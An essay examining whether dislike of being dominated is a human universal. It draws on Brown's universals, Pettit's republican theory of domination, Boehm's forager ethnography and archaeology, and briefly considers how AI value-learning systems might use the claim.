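# Is Aversion to Being Dominated a Human Universal That an AI Could Rely On?

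## What the claim says and what would make it universal

*Human universals, human nature & human culture* (Brown, 2004) defines a human universal as a feature of culture, society, language, behaviour or mind that ethnographers and historians have found among every people they have examined. Donald Brown, an American anthropologist, also compiled the best-known list of universals. Its two entries on power are "dominance/submission" and "resistance to abuse of power, to dominance". Together they mean that in every society some people give way to others and people also push back. Many anthropologists go further and hold that people everywhere dislike being dominated, even where they obey. Whether they are right matters to researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), because a machine that has to work out what people want would be easier to build if it could take some wants for granted, and a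 dislike of being dominated is a natural candidate.

### Brown's list

Brown compiled the list in 1989 and published it two years later in his book *Human Universals*, as an ethnography of an imaginary "Universal People". In *Human Universals (1991)*, an essay looking back on the book, he recalls that he took up the subject partly because he had lost a bet with a colleague who claimed that some sex differences in sexual behaviour are universal.

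The psychologist Steven Pinker brought the list to a wider public by printing it as an appendix to *The Blank Slate* (2002). According to a note at the head of that appendix, *Donald E. Brown's List of Human Universals*, the list consists mainly of "surface" universals, meaning behaviour and overt language that ethnographers had noted. It omits deeper mental structures that only theory and experiment reveal, traits that most but not all cultures show, and traits that appear only where some other trait is present. A survey of this kind could easily miss a dislike that people kept to themselves.

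Both entries on dominance were added after the 1989 list, without a reference or a named society to support them. Some reprints, including a university web copy of Brown's *Human Universals* (2002), merge the additions with the original list in alphabetical order, which hides their later date. The original list included "leaders", "government", "prestige inequalities" and "oligarchy (de facto)", so Brown counted unequal power as universal before he counted resistance to it.

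Brown points out that no one can know the conditions in all societies, so every claim of universality rests on a sample, and most samples have not been rigorous. He has also said he would rethink one of the 1991 entries, the Oedipus complex. The entry on resistance is best taken as a hypothesis from a well-read anthropologist. Its wording is also loose, because someone may resist the abuse of power while accepting power itself. People who object only to bad chiefs are weaker evidence for the claim than people who object to having any chief.

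### Domination, dominance and prestige

Philosophers have given the most exact account of domination. Philip Pettit of Princeton University is the leading figure in neo-republicanism, a school that takes its idea of freedom from ancient Rome. Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that the Romans used *dominatio* for the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will.

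Pettit, who developed the modern concept of domination, defines interference with a person's choice as another agent removing an option, replacing it (for instance, by attaching a penalty to it), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates the choice if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, even if it never does. For example, an employer who could fire a worker for talking politics dominates that choice even while allowing it, because the worker speaks only with the employer's permission. An agent dominates a person, rather than just a single choice, when this power extends to the basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as whom to associate with or where to live.

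The standard illustration is a slave whose master is kind. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, Pettit describes a master so gentle and gullible that the slave easily outwits him. The slave does as he likes nearly all the time, but the Romans still considered him unfree because he had a master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry adds the case of a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less and less interference. On Pettit's definition this slave becomes no freer, because his master has as much power over him as before, whereas he would become freer if freedom meant only being left alone.

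Whether someone is dominated, then, depends on what counts as a check on power. Some republicans think that effective and commonly known rules are enough. Others hold that the people subject to the power must themselves control it. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice. Bob can refuse her the keys on a given evening, but he does so on her instructions, so he does not dominate her. By the same reasoning, people who obey a leader they can remove are not necessarily putting up with domination.

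Domination is subjection to another's power to impose burdens or give orders at will, without an effective check. This definition describes a relationship and leaves open how anyone feels about it. Pettit accepts that people may live under such power without knowing it or recoiling from it. Aversion to domination is a separate, psychological matter, and it could take a weaker or a stronger form. In the weaker form, people dislike the blows, orders and confiscations, while in the stronger form they dislike the bare fact that someone could inflict them. Only the stronger form would trouble a slave whose master was kind. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, expressed it when he wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

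Pettit is arguing with the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who holds that people object above all to ranking beneath someone else and traces this distaste to the pecking orders of other social animals. Biologists and psychologists study those orders as *dominance*, meaning rank held by force, threat or intimidation. The research began with work on chickens published in 1922, and *Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, reviews what has followed. In a stable hierarchy, the weaker party gives up food or space without a fight because it fears being harmed in one. Game theory shows how evolution can favour this. If two animals settle a dispute by some sign, even an arbitrary one such as which arrived first, they avoid the harm of fighting. By six to ten months of age, human infants use size and strength to predict who will yield to whom.

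Prestige is rank that others grant freely because they value a person's skill or knowledge. Zeng and colleagues connect it to the human reliance on learning from others, since deferring to an expert gives people the chance to stay close and learn. Followers seek out a prestigious person out of respect and admiration, but they fear and avoid a dominant one. Zeng and colleagues disagree with researchers who argue that coercion plays little or no part in human status. They add that prestige and dominance can merge, as when a respected leader gains a coalition that can punish disloyal followers.

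Domination and dominance often occur together, but each can occur alone. The kindly master has complete power but threatens nobody. A dominant ape may bully a subordinate without having unchecked power over it, because the subordinate can withhold grooming, refuse help or join a coalition against the bully. Research on rank in animals and small groups is therefore mainly about how individuals react to threats, and gives only indirect evidence on whether people mind unchecked power that its holder doesn't use.

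### Four motives behind one act

Suppose the members of a foraging band drive out a headman who has been giving orders and keeping the best meat. Each member might have had any of at least four motives, which differ in what would have satisfied them.

| Motive | What would have been enough | What would not have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of being dominated | A reliable check on the headman's power | A kinder headman with the same power |
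| Wish for equal shares | An equal division of the meat, even on the headman's orders | A headman under firm control who still took more |
| Wish for autonomy | Freedom to run one's own affairs | Binding orders from the whole band, however fairly it reached them |
| Wish to rule | The headman's position | A band with no headman |

The motives mix in practice, as when a person seeks power over others chiefly to escape their orders. Even so, writers on small-scale societies have often taken acts like this one as proof of a love of equality. Recent work gives reasons to doubt that reading. *Egalitarianism is not Equality* (Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden, 2025) shows that groups known as egalitarian are often unequal in seven domains, among them leadership, gender and reproduction. It proposes defining such groups as ones where most members manage to secure their own resources, status and autonomy.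 *The 'I' in Egalitarianism* (Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hadza hunter-gatherers are averse to inequality mainly when it puts them personally at a disadvantage.

An evolutionary argument supports the same conclusion. *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality* describes a tourist who excuses a pickpocket because the thief is still poorer than he is, and who is then assaulted at home by someone who resents his being better off. Both reactions seem strange, and a mind that worked like this would tolerate real injuries and start needless fights. If this argument is right, the expulsion of a headman is poor evidence of a wish for equal shares. That does not make it good evidence of a dislike of domination, because a wish for autonomy or for power could also explain it.

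### Disliking domination and resisting it

Aversion is a dislike of being dominated, whether or not it shows in behaviour. Resistance is action against domination, from mockery and foot-dragging to flight and revolt. A servant may hate his position but do nothing about it because he has no allies and nowhere to go. A rival who leads a revolt may have no objection to domination once he is in charge.

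Research on other universals supports distinguishing a mental trait from the behavior it produces. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that most societies sing lullabies, but the Northern Aché of Paraguay appear to have lost them after their population collapsed several times. The mental capacities behind lullabies seem universal even though the singing is not. Brown makes a similar point about conflicting motives. People who fast with a group ignore their hunger for a time to keep the group's approval, and nobody concludes that they do not feel hunger.

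Submission can work in the same way. Subordinates grant dominant individuals the privileges of rank "with resistance when possible", as Zeng and colleagues put it. That would explain how both of Brown's entries could be true, since the same person might submit when the odds are bad and resist when they improve.

The distinction reconciles the claim with the long record of people living quietly under kings and masters, but if every quiet subject counts as a secret resenter, no observation could count against the claim. A fair test needs signs of dislike other than open resistance, such as what people do when the risk of punishment falls, where they go when they can leave, or what they tell someone who cannot report them.

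### Kinds of universal

An absolute universal, such as language or music, appears among all known peoples. A near-universal has a few exceptions. Making fire is a near-universal, because there are good reports of a very few peoples who used fire without knowing how to make it. A statistical universal appears in unrelated societies more often than chance would predict. Brown's example is the word for the pupil of the eye, which in surprisingly many languages refers to a little person, apparently because people everywhere see their own small reflection there. A conditional universal appears wherever some condition holds. Brown compares it to a callus, which many hands lack but which steady friction will produce.

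Resistance to domination looks most like the callus, because people cannot resist a domineering chief where there is none, and they may resist only where they have allies, weapons or somewhere else to live. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that foragers generally have such means, and that ordinary members of a band jointly control anyone who tries to rule them. Brown writes that in such cases the real universal is the underlying rule or mechanism, which here would be the aversion together with whatever leads people to act on it when they can.

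A trait found in every society also need not be found in every person. Every known society has music, for example, but not everyone makes it. The University of Wisconsin Extension's *LSC Family and Diversity Issues Supplement* (2015) lists five categories of universal, including traits of all normal adults, such as walking on two legs; traits of all cultures, such as religion; and traits of some members of every population, such as homicide and depression. Resistance to domination could fall into this last group. If each society contained a few people who could not bear a master while the rest hardly minded, resistance would occur everywhere even though most people lacked the aversion. A field report of villagers mocking a chief shows that somebody objected, but not how many people did.

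Psychologists have mistaken common patterns for universal ones before. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that the five-factor model of personality holds up well in wealthy, industrialised populations, but that personality varies along two dimensions instead of five among the Tsimane of Bolivia, who live by foraging and farming.

### Three ways an AI might rely on the claim

Value learning is the design of AI systems that work out what people want from evidence, instead of receiving a full description in advance. Researchers pursue it because nobody can write that description: people want too many things, and every rule about their wants has exceptions. The evidence may be the choices people make, the ratings they give to a system's answers, or what they have written. In its simplest form the method starts with several hypotheses about what a person wants and weighs them by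 a standard rule of probability:

P(want | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | want) × P(want)

The term on the left is the probability that a person has a certain want, given what the person did. It is proportional to how likely someone with that want would be to act this way, multiplied by how likely the want was before anyone observed the action. Such a system could use the claim about domination at more than one point.

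A designer might have an AI assume by default that a person probably doesn't want to be dominated. An assistant that manages a family's shared accounts would then avoid giving one member unchecked control of the others' money, even if nobody had told it not to. For this default to work, the aversion has to be common among individuals, not just present in every society. Exceptions do little harm as long as evidence about a particular person can override the default. It also doesn't matter for this purpose whether people ever resist being dominated.

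The claim might also be used to predict that people will resist domination. For example, a planning system might use it to forecast whether villagers will obey or evade an official who can seize their land at will. A forecast based on aversion alone would wrongly predict many revolts, because the villagers' response also depends on their allies, whether they can leave and the likely punishment.

The riskiest use of the claim is to treat resistance as a signal. A system might assume that people dislike domination and protest against what they dislike, and then read silence as consent. Suppose that a hundred people live under an unchecked power, ninety of them dislike it, and one in ten of those ninety protests. Ninety-one people stay silent, and the system would be wrong about eighty-one of them, even though the aversion is nearly universal.

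Protests are an even poorer guide where people do not know that anyone has power over them. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that advertising and social-media algorithms already dominate their users in Pettit's sense, because they can influence behaviour and thought without users noticing, and users have few ways to hold anyone to account. Users who do not notice the influence will not complain about it, so a system that relied on complaints would record them as satisfied.

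## How egalitarian foragers and tribes control would-be rulers

If people dislike being dominated, the dislike should be easiest to observe where they are free to act on it. Mobile hunter-gatherers nearly have that freedom. They can walk away from a bully, they own little that he could seize, and the men carry hunting weapons. Anthropologists call many of these societies egalitarian, along with many farming and herding peoples who have no powerful chiefs. Christopher Boehm gave the best-known account of how these societies stay egalitarian.

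### Boehm's thesis

The claim that people everywhere dislike domination owes much of its credibility to an argument Boehm set out in a 1993 article. He writes that "egalitarian behavior arises from dislike of being dominated" in a passage that the P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation* reproduces. Boehm was a cultural anthropologist who lived for several years among Serbs in Herzegovina and later studied wild chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania.

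Boehm (1999), in *Hierarchy in the Forest*, notes that chimpanzees and gorillas live in hierarchies, as do people in chiefdoms and states, but nomadic foragers have almost none. He argues that humans nevertheless had a taste for hierarchy all along. His ambivalence model holds that human nature contains conflicting tendencies: people try to dominate, they submit to those who are stronger, and they resent having to submit. Boehm (2000), in *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control*, explains this resentment by arguing that adults in a species with strong status rivalry tend to behave dominantly and therefore dislike being dominated themselves.

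These tendencies give people a reason to bargain. According to a summary for students at SIUE, a university in Illinois, people want to dominate if possible, but above all to avoid being dominated. Boehm estimates that an average nomadic band has about six adult hunters. If six evenly matched men fought for control, each would have a one-in-six chance of ruling and a five-in-six chance of being ruled. A man who dislikes being ruled more than he enjoys ruling does better to give up his chance, as long as the others do the same. This bargain is less attractive to someone much stronger or more ambitious than the rest, and such people keep challenging it.

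The other members therefore have to enforce equality. The whole group forms a coalition, with shared values about how a person should behave, and punishes anyone who tries to rise above the rest. Boehm calls the result a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the rank and file control the people who would otherwise control them, and he stresses that they do this deliberately. They also have a practical reason to restrain a bully, who could take most of the meat from a large kill and wreck the sharing that protects every family against bad luck in hunting.

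Other anthropologists dispute parts of Boehm's account. David Erdal and Andrew Whiten hold that resistance to dominant individuals weakens hierarchy without reversing it, and they point out that egalitarian groups still have leaders. Robert Kelly denies that humans have an innate tendency to dominate. Boehm replies that natural selection would favour such a tendency in any animal that competes face to face, but he concedes that the hypothesis may be hard to falsify.

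If he is right, the aversion should exist in kingdoms as well as in bands, because it comes from a rivalry that all humans share. It would also be selfish, since a person could hate being dominated and still be glad to dominate others.

### From gossip to killing

Most control is mild. People in a band know that others constantly discuss their conduct, so most take care not to get a bad name. This talk can turn into open criticism. Among the Pintupi of Australia, the anthropologist Fred Myers heard of a community leader who seemed to think himself better than the rest and made decisions on his own. Opinion turned against him, and then people criticised him directly. When he died in the middle of a ceremony, they assumed that his conduct had invited sorcery. The Pintupi expected older men to take responsibility, so they objected to his abuse of leadership rather than to leadership itself.

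Ridicule is harsher. The classic description is Richard Lee's account of the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert, whom anthropologists now usually call the Ju/'hoansi. A hunter who has killed a large animal must come home, sit down in silence and, when asked, say that he saw hardly anything. The people who go to carry in the meat then complain loudly that he has dragged them out for a pile of bones. The !Kung also trade arrows, and the owner of the first arrow to hit the animal gets the credit and shares out the meat, even if he was not there. As a result, the best hunters often do not share out the meat from their own kills.

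A !Kung healer explained the mockery to Lee. A young man who kills much meat comes to think of himself as a chief and of the others as his servants. They cannot accept this, the healer said, because "someday his pride will make him kill somebody". They fear what a dominant man might do, but they also refuse to be his servants before he has given an order or hurt anyone. They could be objecting to his having power over them, or equally to ranking below him.

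The !Kung also told Lee that of course they had headmen, since "each of us is headman over himself". The joke sums up what Boehm found in many places fairly well, but it could express a wish for autonomy at least as well as a dislike of domination. In other groups, people more clearly mocked attempts to gain power. When a Hadza man in Tanzania tried to get others to work for him, they let him see that they found it funny. Among the Paliyans of India, some men invoked the gods to strengthen their leadership during a crisis, and the others made fun of both the men and the gods.

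People can also simply disobey. In the 1960s, the anthropologist Jean Briggs lived with the Utku, an Inuit band of fewer than three dozen people in northern Canada, as the adoptive daughter of a man called Inuttiaq. Inuttiaq led the band's Christian services, and at certain points he told the congregation to stand. At first they did, but more and more of them ignored him, until most stayed seated and he stopped asking. This episode is some of the best evidence in Boehm's book because standing up takes almost no effort. Obeying didn't threaten the Utku's food or safety, so they may well have objected to the orders themselves. Boehm assumes that they worried about where Inuttiaq's boldness might lead, but they may also have found the new etiquette tiresome.

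The Utku used the next sanction, shunning, on Briggs herself. They regard anger as dangerous, and she could not hide hers. Once, when slush from the roof fell into her typewriter, she threw a knife into a pile of fish, and her visitors left at once. Later, some sportsmen who had flown in by seaplane borrowed the band's two canoes, wrecked one and asked to keep using the other. Briggs told them angrily that the Utku depended on it. Inuttiaq, whom she had put in an awkward position, agreed to lend it anyway, and she walked off in tears. For about three months afterwards, hardly anyone visited her, and those who did soon left. The Utku relented after someone explained that she had been angry on their behalf.

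Briggs attributes the ostracism to her displays of emotion. Boehm accepts this but adds a political reason: she had tried to make a decision for the whole group. Even so, the case doesn't fit his argument well, because the only other person the Utku kept at a distance was a woman named Niqi, for bad temper and stinginess, and Boehm agrees that her case had little to do with power. The Utku's response to the sportsmen who borrowed their canoes is more revealing. They had told Briggs in private that they resented the borrowing, yet they gave in to every request. The same people had refused to stand up in church for one of their own.

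A group can also send someone away or leave him. The Aranda of Australia sent an older man away for several weeks because he had tried to take over other people's ritual rights. Followers often find it easier to leave than to send someone away. Geronimo's Apache followers refused to go on with him when his campaigns became nearly suicidal, and the Batek of Malaysia moved away from men who were too belligerent. Leaving is a weaker sign of aversion to domination than it may appear, since Geronimo's followers had a good reason to go even if they didn't object to taking orders.

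Killing is the last resort. Boehm found that groups used it against men whom everyone was afraid to criticise, mostly repeat murderers and shamans who threatened people with sorcery. The Netsilik Inuit executed a shaman who had begun to dominate them, and Aborigines in Arnhem Land killed aggressive men who tried to do the same. Often the group asked one of the man's own relatives to kill him, so that no other kinsman would feel bound to take revenge. Even the strongest person in a Hadza camp has reason to be careful, because a man can shoot a sleeping enemy.

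These killings show that foragers will take great risks to get rid of a tyrant, but they are poor evidence of why, because anyone would want to get rid of a neighbour who keeps murdering people. In one case from a colony of Inuit outcasts, a man took another man's wife and taunted the husband, then took a second man's wife and forbade that husband to speak to her. One of the husbands killed him with another man's help. This looks more like private revenge than a community defending its freedom.

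A group that can mock, shun and kill people has a lot of power over its members. Boehm describes bands as highly conformist, and the G/wi of the Kalahari put strong pressure on a minority to accept the majority's decision. *Nightmare egalitarianism* (Buitron, Mühlfried and Steinmüller, 2026) discusses the envy, mistrust and violence that can come with making people equal. *The Evolution of Equality* (McCall and Widerquist, 2015) notes that some egalitarian foragers enforce their norms so strictly that they create much social tension. The band itself dominates its members if they have no check on it. Foragers usually have one, because they take part in the decisions and can join another band, but it is weak for an unpopular person whom no other band will take.

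### Tribes

Boehm found much the same pattern among tribes, by which he means small, independent communities that farm or herd. The Yanomamo of the Amazon give great prestige to successful warriors, but a village headman cannot tell another man what to do. One headman who wanted the village centre tidy for a feast began raking it himself and left once others had joined in. The Mae Enga of New Guinea debate at length before going to war, and their leaders keep quiet until they can see which way opinion is moving.

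War strains this arrangement because a battle leaves no time for a meeting. The Nuer of East Africa could put thousands of warriors into the field against their neighbours, but whatever system of command they used disappeared when the fighting ended. People who dislike domination can evidently accept orders for a limited task. The lack of authority also makes feuds hard to contain. No Yanomamo headman has the power to stop one, so a village often splits after a killing, and raids and revenge account for about a quarter of deaths among adult men.

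Leaders in egalitarian societies do not always share the general enthusiasm for equality. Arapaho hunters in North America wanted their chiefs to be strong with whites and humble at home, and the chiefs hated having to be humble. This fits Boehm's view that the ambition to rule survives in such societies and that other people suppress it.

### How Boehm chose his cases

Boehm did most of this research in 1981 and 1982 at Harvard's Tozzer Library, where he surveyed hundreds of egalitarian bands and tribes. He covered perhaps half of the ethnography available in English or French and favoured the better studies. He found a few dozen usable reports of punishment in scores of works on foragers. The reports describe people punishing an "upstart", his word for anyone who tries to rise above the rest, and many are a sentence or two long.

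Cross-cultural researchers normally draw a sample, but he says he used any source that contained useful information. He argues that a sample would have been statistically invalid because so few ethnographers wrote about the subject. Most ethnographers had gone to study something else, stayed a year or two and spoke the language imperfectly. They would have had little to record when a group controlled its bullies with something as subtle as a cool greeting.

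Boehm's collection is good evidence that levelling exists and is not confined to one region. He has clear cases from Africa, Asia, Australia and both Americas, among peoples who had no recent contact with one another. He found reports of desertion on two continents and of execution on three. But he cannot say what share of bands act this way, how often upstarts succeed, or how many members of a band join in willingly. Where an ethnography does not mention levelling, the people may never have needed it, may have done it too quietly for the ethnographer to notice, or may not have minded being led.

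To guard against bias, Boehm also looked for small societies that a powerful individual had taken over. He found no case of lifelong rule among nomadic foragers, but he did find a shaman in Greenland who had killed repeatedly. The shaman's frightened neighbours treated him with respect, though they may have silently hated him, and he was still in that position when the observers left. Boehm presumes that someone eventually stopped him or that the Greenlanders were unusual.

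The evidence on tribes has a further weakness. Boehm defines a tribe partly by its egalitarian values and its refusal of strong leadership, so a farming people who accepted a powerful chief would not count as one. Tribes are therefore egalitarian by definition. His claim about nomadic foragers does not have this problem, because he identifies them by how they live.

Boehm's category of upstart is also very wide. It includes the greedy, the boastful, murderers and men who steal wives, as well as people who give orders. When Boehm was a student among the Navajo, he jumped up to give his host a watermelon before the usual pleasantries were over, and the man never received him again. Boehm later decided that he had violated egalitarian values, but he may just have been rude. Anyone who treats rudeness, theft and tyranny as the same offence will find resistance to domination almost anywhere.

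### Whom the rules protect

Boehm limits his claim to the "main political actors", the people who take part when a group decides where to move or whether to fight. These always include the adult men, but they include women fully only in some societies, mainly those where women hunt as men do. Authority can develop much more freely within the household. Inuttiaq could not make his neighbours stand up in church, but he could give orders to his wife and younger kinsmen, and Briggs thought Inuttiaq's wife ran to obey more quickly than other wives did.

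When a visiting scientist refused to believe that the Ona, foragers of Tierra del Fuego, had no chief, an Ona man replied that they had many: all the men were captains and all the women were sailors. Yanomamo men take no orders from a headman, but they beat their wives severely. One headman did step in when a husband seemed about to kill his wife, but her death would also have set two large clans against each other.

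Women as well as men gossip, ridicule and ostracise in these societies, and women help to decide on executions even where men carry them out. Among the Ju/'hoansi, older women are especially likely to start public criticism. The position of women varies greatly between foraging peoples. Among the Agta of the Philippines, women hunt wild boar in groups with dogs and arrows, and they have a major say in decisions. But Kelly judged that earlier writers had asserted equality between the sexes more often than they had demonstrated it.

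This leaves a large gap in the evidence. A universal aversion would have to include wives, daughters and young men, but Boehm's cases mostly concern the feelings of male household heads, and he says he sets aside domination within families. Women may resent a domineering husband as much as men resent a domineering chief but have less chance to act on it. The primatologist Barbara Smuts points out that women often leave their own kin at marriage and are less likely to form political alliances, so they lack the coalition on which Boehm's bargain depends. That could explain their weaker resistance without any difference in feeling, but a researcher would have to ask the women to find out.

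These men object to being dominated rather than to domination in general. Many of them exercise a kind of authority over their families that they would not tolerate from a neighbour.

### Four African societies

James Woodburn, an anthropologist who worked with the Hadza, offered an explanation in 1982 for why some foragers are more egalitarian than others. Immediate-return foragers eat most of what they get within days. Everyone has access to the land, materials and weapons needed to make a living, so nobody depends on a particular person's goodwill. Delayed-return foragers put work into things they will use later, such as stored food. They have property to defend and inherit, which ties them into relationships that are harder to leave. In some of these societies, men hold the right to give their female relatives in marriage.

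*Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison so far. It uses a large database of ethnographies in which staff have indexed every paragraph by subject. The first search covered 73 hunting and gathering cultures worldwide. In the first 400 paragraphs, the researchers found little mention of egalitarianism and more descriptions of some form of hierarchy, which is a reason to be cautious about claiming that foragers are egalitarian everywhere. The researchers warn that their search terms, which concerned prestige and social stratification, may have skewed this result.

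They then read 666 paragraphs on four African peoples with no recent common ancestry: the Hadza, the Mbuti of the Congo rainforest, the San of southern Africa (who include the !Kung) and the Okiek of Kenya and Tanzania. The Okiek are the delayed-return society of the four. They inherit beehives and livestock from their fathers, and their lineages control the rights to honey on particular tracts of land.

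Thomson and colleagues found six kinds of practice that help to keep people equal:

- moving camp, or leaving one group for another
- open access to resources and skills
- sharing food and goods
- leadership without the power to command
- making decisions and settling disputes by discussion
- enforcing norms through ritual, ridicule and punishment

They break these down into twenty-one specific practices. The Mbuti and San have all of them, the Hadza have eighteen and the Okiek ten.

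The Okiek result supports Woodburn, but which practices are missing matters more for the question of domination. The missing ones mostly concern wealth, sharing and movement. The Okiek have all four practices that concern leadership: they have no hereditary rulers, give no internal authority to people who deal with outsiders, choose leaders for their personal qualities and punish leaders who become too assertive. They refuse to have a master but make little effort to equalise property. A wish for equal shares and a dislike of being ruled can therefore occur separately in a whole society, as well as in one person's mind.

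The Hadza do not fit Boehm's picture of a united group very well, which suggests that people can avoid a ruler without governing as a coalition. According to Woodburn, the Hadza have no procedure for making joint decisions and stress individual independence. A Hadza who dislikes someone's behaviour can move to another camp, and everyone is aware that the men own poisoned arrows. Thomson and colleagues conclude that people in all three immediate-return societies combine against domineering individuals, but they find such coordination mainly among the Mbuti and San.

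The numbers are limited by what ethnographers chose to describe. The researchers could use only 43 paragraphs on the Okiek, compared with 307 on the San. The Okiek paragraphs do not discuss sharing, but that does not mean the Okiek do not share. Thomson and colleagues also chose these four peoples partly because these peoples had shaped the idea of an egalitarian society. Much of the material comes from Lee, Woodburn and Colin Turnbull, on whom Boehm also relied, so the agreement between the two studies is less independent than it looks.

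Thomson and colleagues suggest that the six kinds of practice may be conditional universals. The Hadza's neighbours show how closely such practices depend on a way of life. The Datoga herd cattle on the same land and often marry Hadza, yet they have formal leaders, inherited wealth and household elders who leave the physical work to others. Settling down can also change a people's politics within a generation. When the Lanoh of Malaysia moved into larger communities in the late twentieth century, elders began to compete for leadership and to interfere in younger people's decisions, which they defended as necessary for cohesion and security.

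### Equality or independence

The review by Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden challenges the assumption that these peoples want equality at all. The seven domains in which the two anthropologists find inequality are:

- embodied capital, such as strength and skill
- social capital, meaning kin, allies and exchange partners
- leadership
- gender
- age and knowledge
- material capital, including rights to land
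- reproduction

These advantages tend to reinforce one another. *Leadership in an Egalitarian Society* found that the Tsimane of Bolivia, who forage and farm, elect leaders who are physically strong and have more kin and exchange partners than others.

Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden propose that self-interest, rather than a desire for equality, explains why nobody takes charge in these groups. In their account, people want food, standing and control over their own lives. To get them, they demand a share of a neighbour's kill, pool risks, humble anyone who becomes self-important, build a good reputation, insist on being consulted and leave when they are unhappy. Relative equality is a by-product, so their definition of an egalitarian society requires only that most members obtain food, standing and control over their own lives.

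This removes one common argument for the claim that people dislike being dominated, which is that foragers level their leaders because they love fairness. The claim doesn't depend on that argument, because domination is different from inequality. A skilled hunter who has more children than his neighbour does not dominate him. But a man who controls the only waterhole may dominate everyone, even if he shares the water equally. Boehm wrote that foragers want mutual respect that leaves each person's autonomy intact, not absolute equality. The new definition emphasizes autonomy, which makes it closer to his idea of a dislike of subordination.

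However, it does not establish that idea. Autonomy is one of three motives in the new account, and the other two can produce the same behaviour. People who mock a boastful hunter may be guarding their own status, and those who demand meat may just be hungry. Laws (2022), in *Egalitarianism*, points out that foragers also defend their independence against one another's claims by refusing requests or hiding their possessions. Isolating a dislike of domination would require cases in which people refused a leader who had taken nothing and insulted nobody. Inuttiaq's church services come close, but few accounts are that detailed.

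The word "most" in the definition is also a problem because it can hide differences between people. In a published commentary, *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, Meliou and Ramoglou (2026) accept the emphasis on self-interest but argue that people differ in how well they can pursue it. Even if everyone is free to leave a camp, leaving is harder for someone with small children, a weak body or no relatives elsewhere. Age, sex and family connections also affect whose opinion counts in a meeting, even when everyone may speak. Meliou and Ramoglou add that these disadvantages combine, so a young woman far from her kin may be worse off than her age or sex alone would suggest. The people most exposed to domination would then be the least likely to leave or protest.

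## Unequal foragers, the archaeological record and evolutionary models

Boehm based his account on foragers who move often and store little. Other foragers settled down, stored food for the winter and lived under hereditary rulers, and some kept slaves. Many anthropologists have treated such societies as late exceptions to a long egalitarian past. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, argue that societies already varied in that period, which ran from about 129,000 years ago to the end of the last Ice Age, about 11,700 years ago. They accept that some people then lived in small, mobile, fairly equal bands, but they think that others lived in large, settled communities with inherited rank.

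### Foragers with rulers and slaves

Singh and Glowacki list foragers in 34 regions who stayed in one place for at least part of the year. They mark 17 of the 34 as unequal, meaning that people there differed greatly in wealth, had fixed ranks or lived under leaders who could coerce them. This category is broader than domination. But archaeologists know many of the remaining peoples only from excavation and may have missed inequality that left no trace.

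The Calusa of southern Florida had something close to a state. When the Spanish described them in the mid-1500s, a hereditary ruler governed 50 to 60 villages for life, collected tribute and supported full-time soldiers and religious specialists. The Calusa grew a few plants, but their wealth came from fishing.

On the Pacific coast of North America, peoples such as the Tlingit and Haida relied heavily on fish that swim upriver to breed. Societies on this coast included nobles, commoners and slaves. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (Morgan, Watson and colleagues, 2026) mentions archaeological signs of slavery there, along with elaborate burials. Slavery is clearly a form of domination, and here it existed without farming or a state. That people were enslaved does not show that they accepted their position. Their owners, like the household heads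 in Boehm's cases, were willing to dominate others.

Coercion also occurred in smaller and more mobile groups. Singh and Glowacki cite a comparison of 59 societies, including 13 foraging peoples. Some of the foraging peoples had coercive leaders, though such leaders were less common among them than in other kinds of society. Among the Khanti of western Siberia, shamans and elders reportedly used poor people "like slaves". Shamans in many places have turned a reputation for supernatural power into political authority.

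Even the !Kung, the most common example of forager equality, may once have been less equal than Lee found them in the 1960s. Fourie, in 1928, and Lorna Marshall, who described the Nyae Nyae area in the 1950s, both reported that leadership was hereditary and open only to men. They also wrote that people regarded the leader as the true owner of the waterhole, and Marshall added that visitors were supposed to ask him before taking water. But Marshall thought leaders could not coerce anyone and mostly voiced what the group had agreed, while Fourie thought they had considerable influence.

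This leadership declined after herders moved into the area in the 1920s. Tswana headmen took control of !Kung land with state backing, and !Kung families became clients of Tswana and Herero herders. Singh and Glowacki say it is unclear what authority looked like before then. A leader who could refuse people water had real power over anyone who depended on his waterhole, but if custom obliged him to agree, asking was only a courtesy. The !Kung habit of mocking proud hunters may be very old, or it may have flourished once outsiders took over the leaders' work. According to *The Evolution of Equality*, the !Kung are also at the extreme end of the range among egalitarian foragers in how strictly they enforce sharing and modesty, because the risk of going hungry is so high where they live.

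### What Ice Age remains can show

The argument that ancient societies varied just as much is indirect. Recent foragers have tended to settle down and become unequal where food was dense, rich and predictable. Singh and Glowacki point to 27 African sites from the Middle Stone Age, about 130,000 to 40,000 years ago, where people got such food from coasts and rivers. Four of the sites have shell middens, which are solid heaps of shell from long use of the same shore. Singh and Glowacki reason that if these people were much like modern humans, some of them should have formed ranked societies too. The sites contain evidence of what people ate, but no direct evidence of chiefs or slaves.

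Defenders of the egalitarian model think that settled foragers are a poor guide to the distant past. Boehm left them out of his database of 150 peoples he considered suitable models for the Late Pleistocene. Frank Marlowe, who studied the Hadza, accepted that they "may not have been rare" just before the Ice Age ended, but he excluded them from models of earlier periods. One reason is that such societies usually live on fish and shellfish, which archaeologists long believed people had begun to exploit only recently. Singh and Glowacki make the good point that people in southern Africa were systematically gathering shellfish by about 160,000 years ago.

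The lack of remains is harder to answer. Most of the Pleistocene sites with signs of settled or unequal foragers are in Europe and around the Mediterranean, and most are less than 35,000 years old. Singh and Glowacki reply that few archaeologists have worked in Africa and that the sea has risen by about 120 metres since the coldest part of the Ice Age, covering the coasts where such people would have lived. This might explain why evidence is missing, but it isn't evidence that such people lived in those places.

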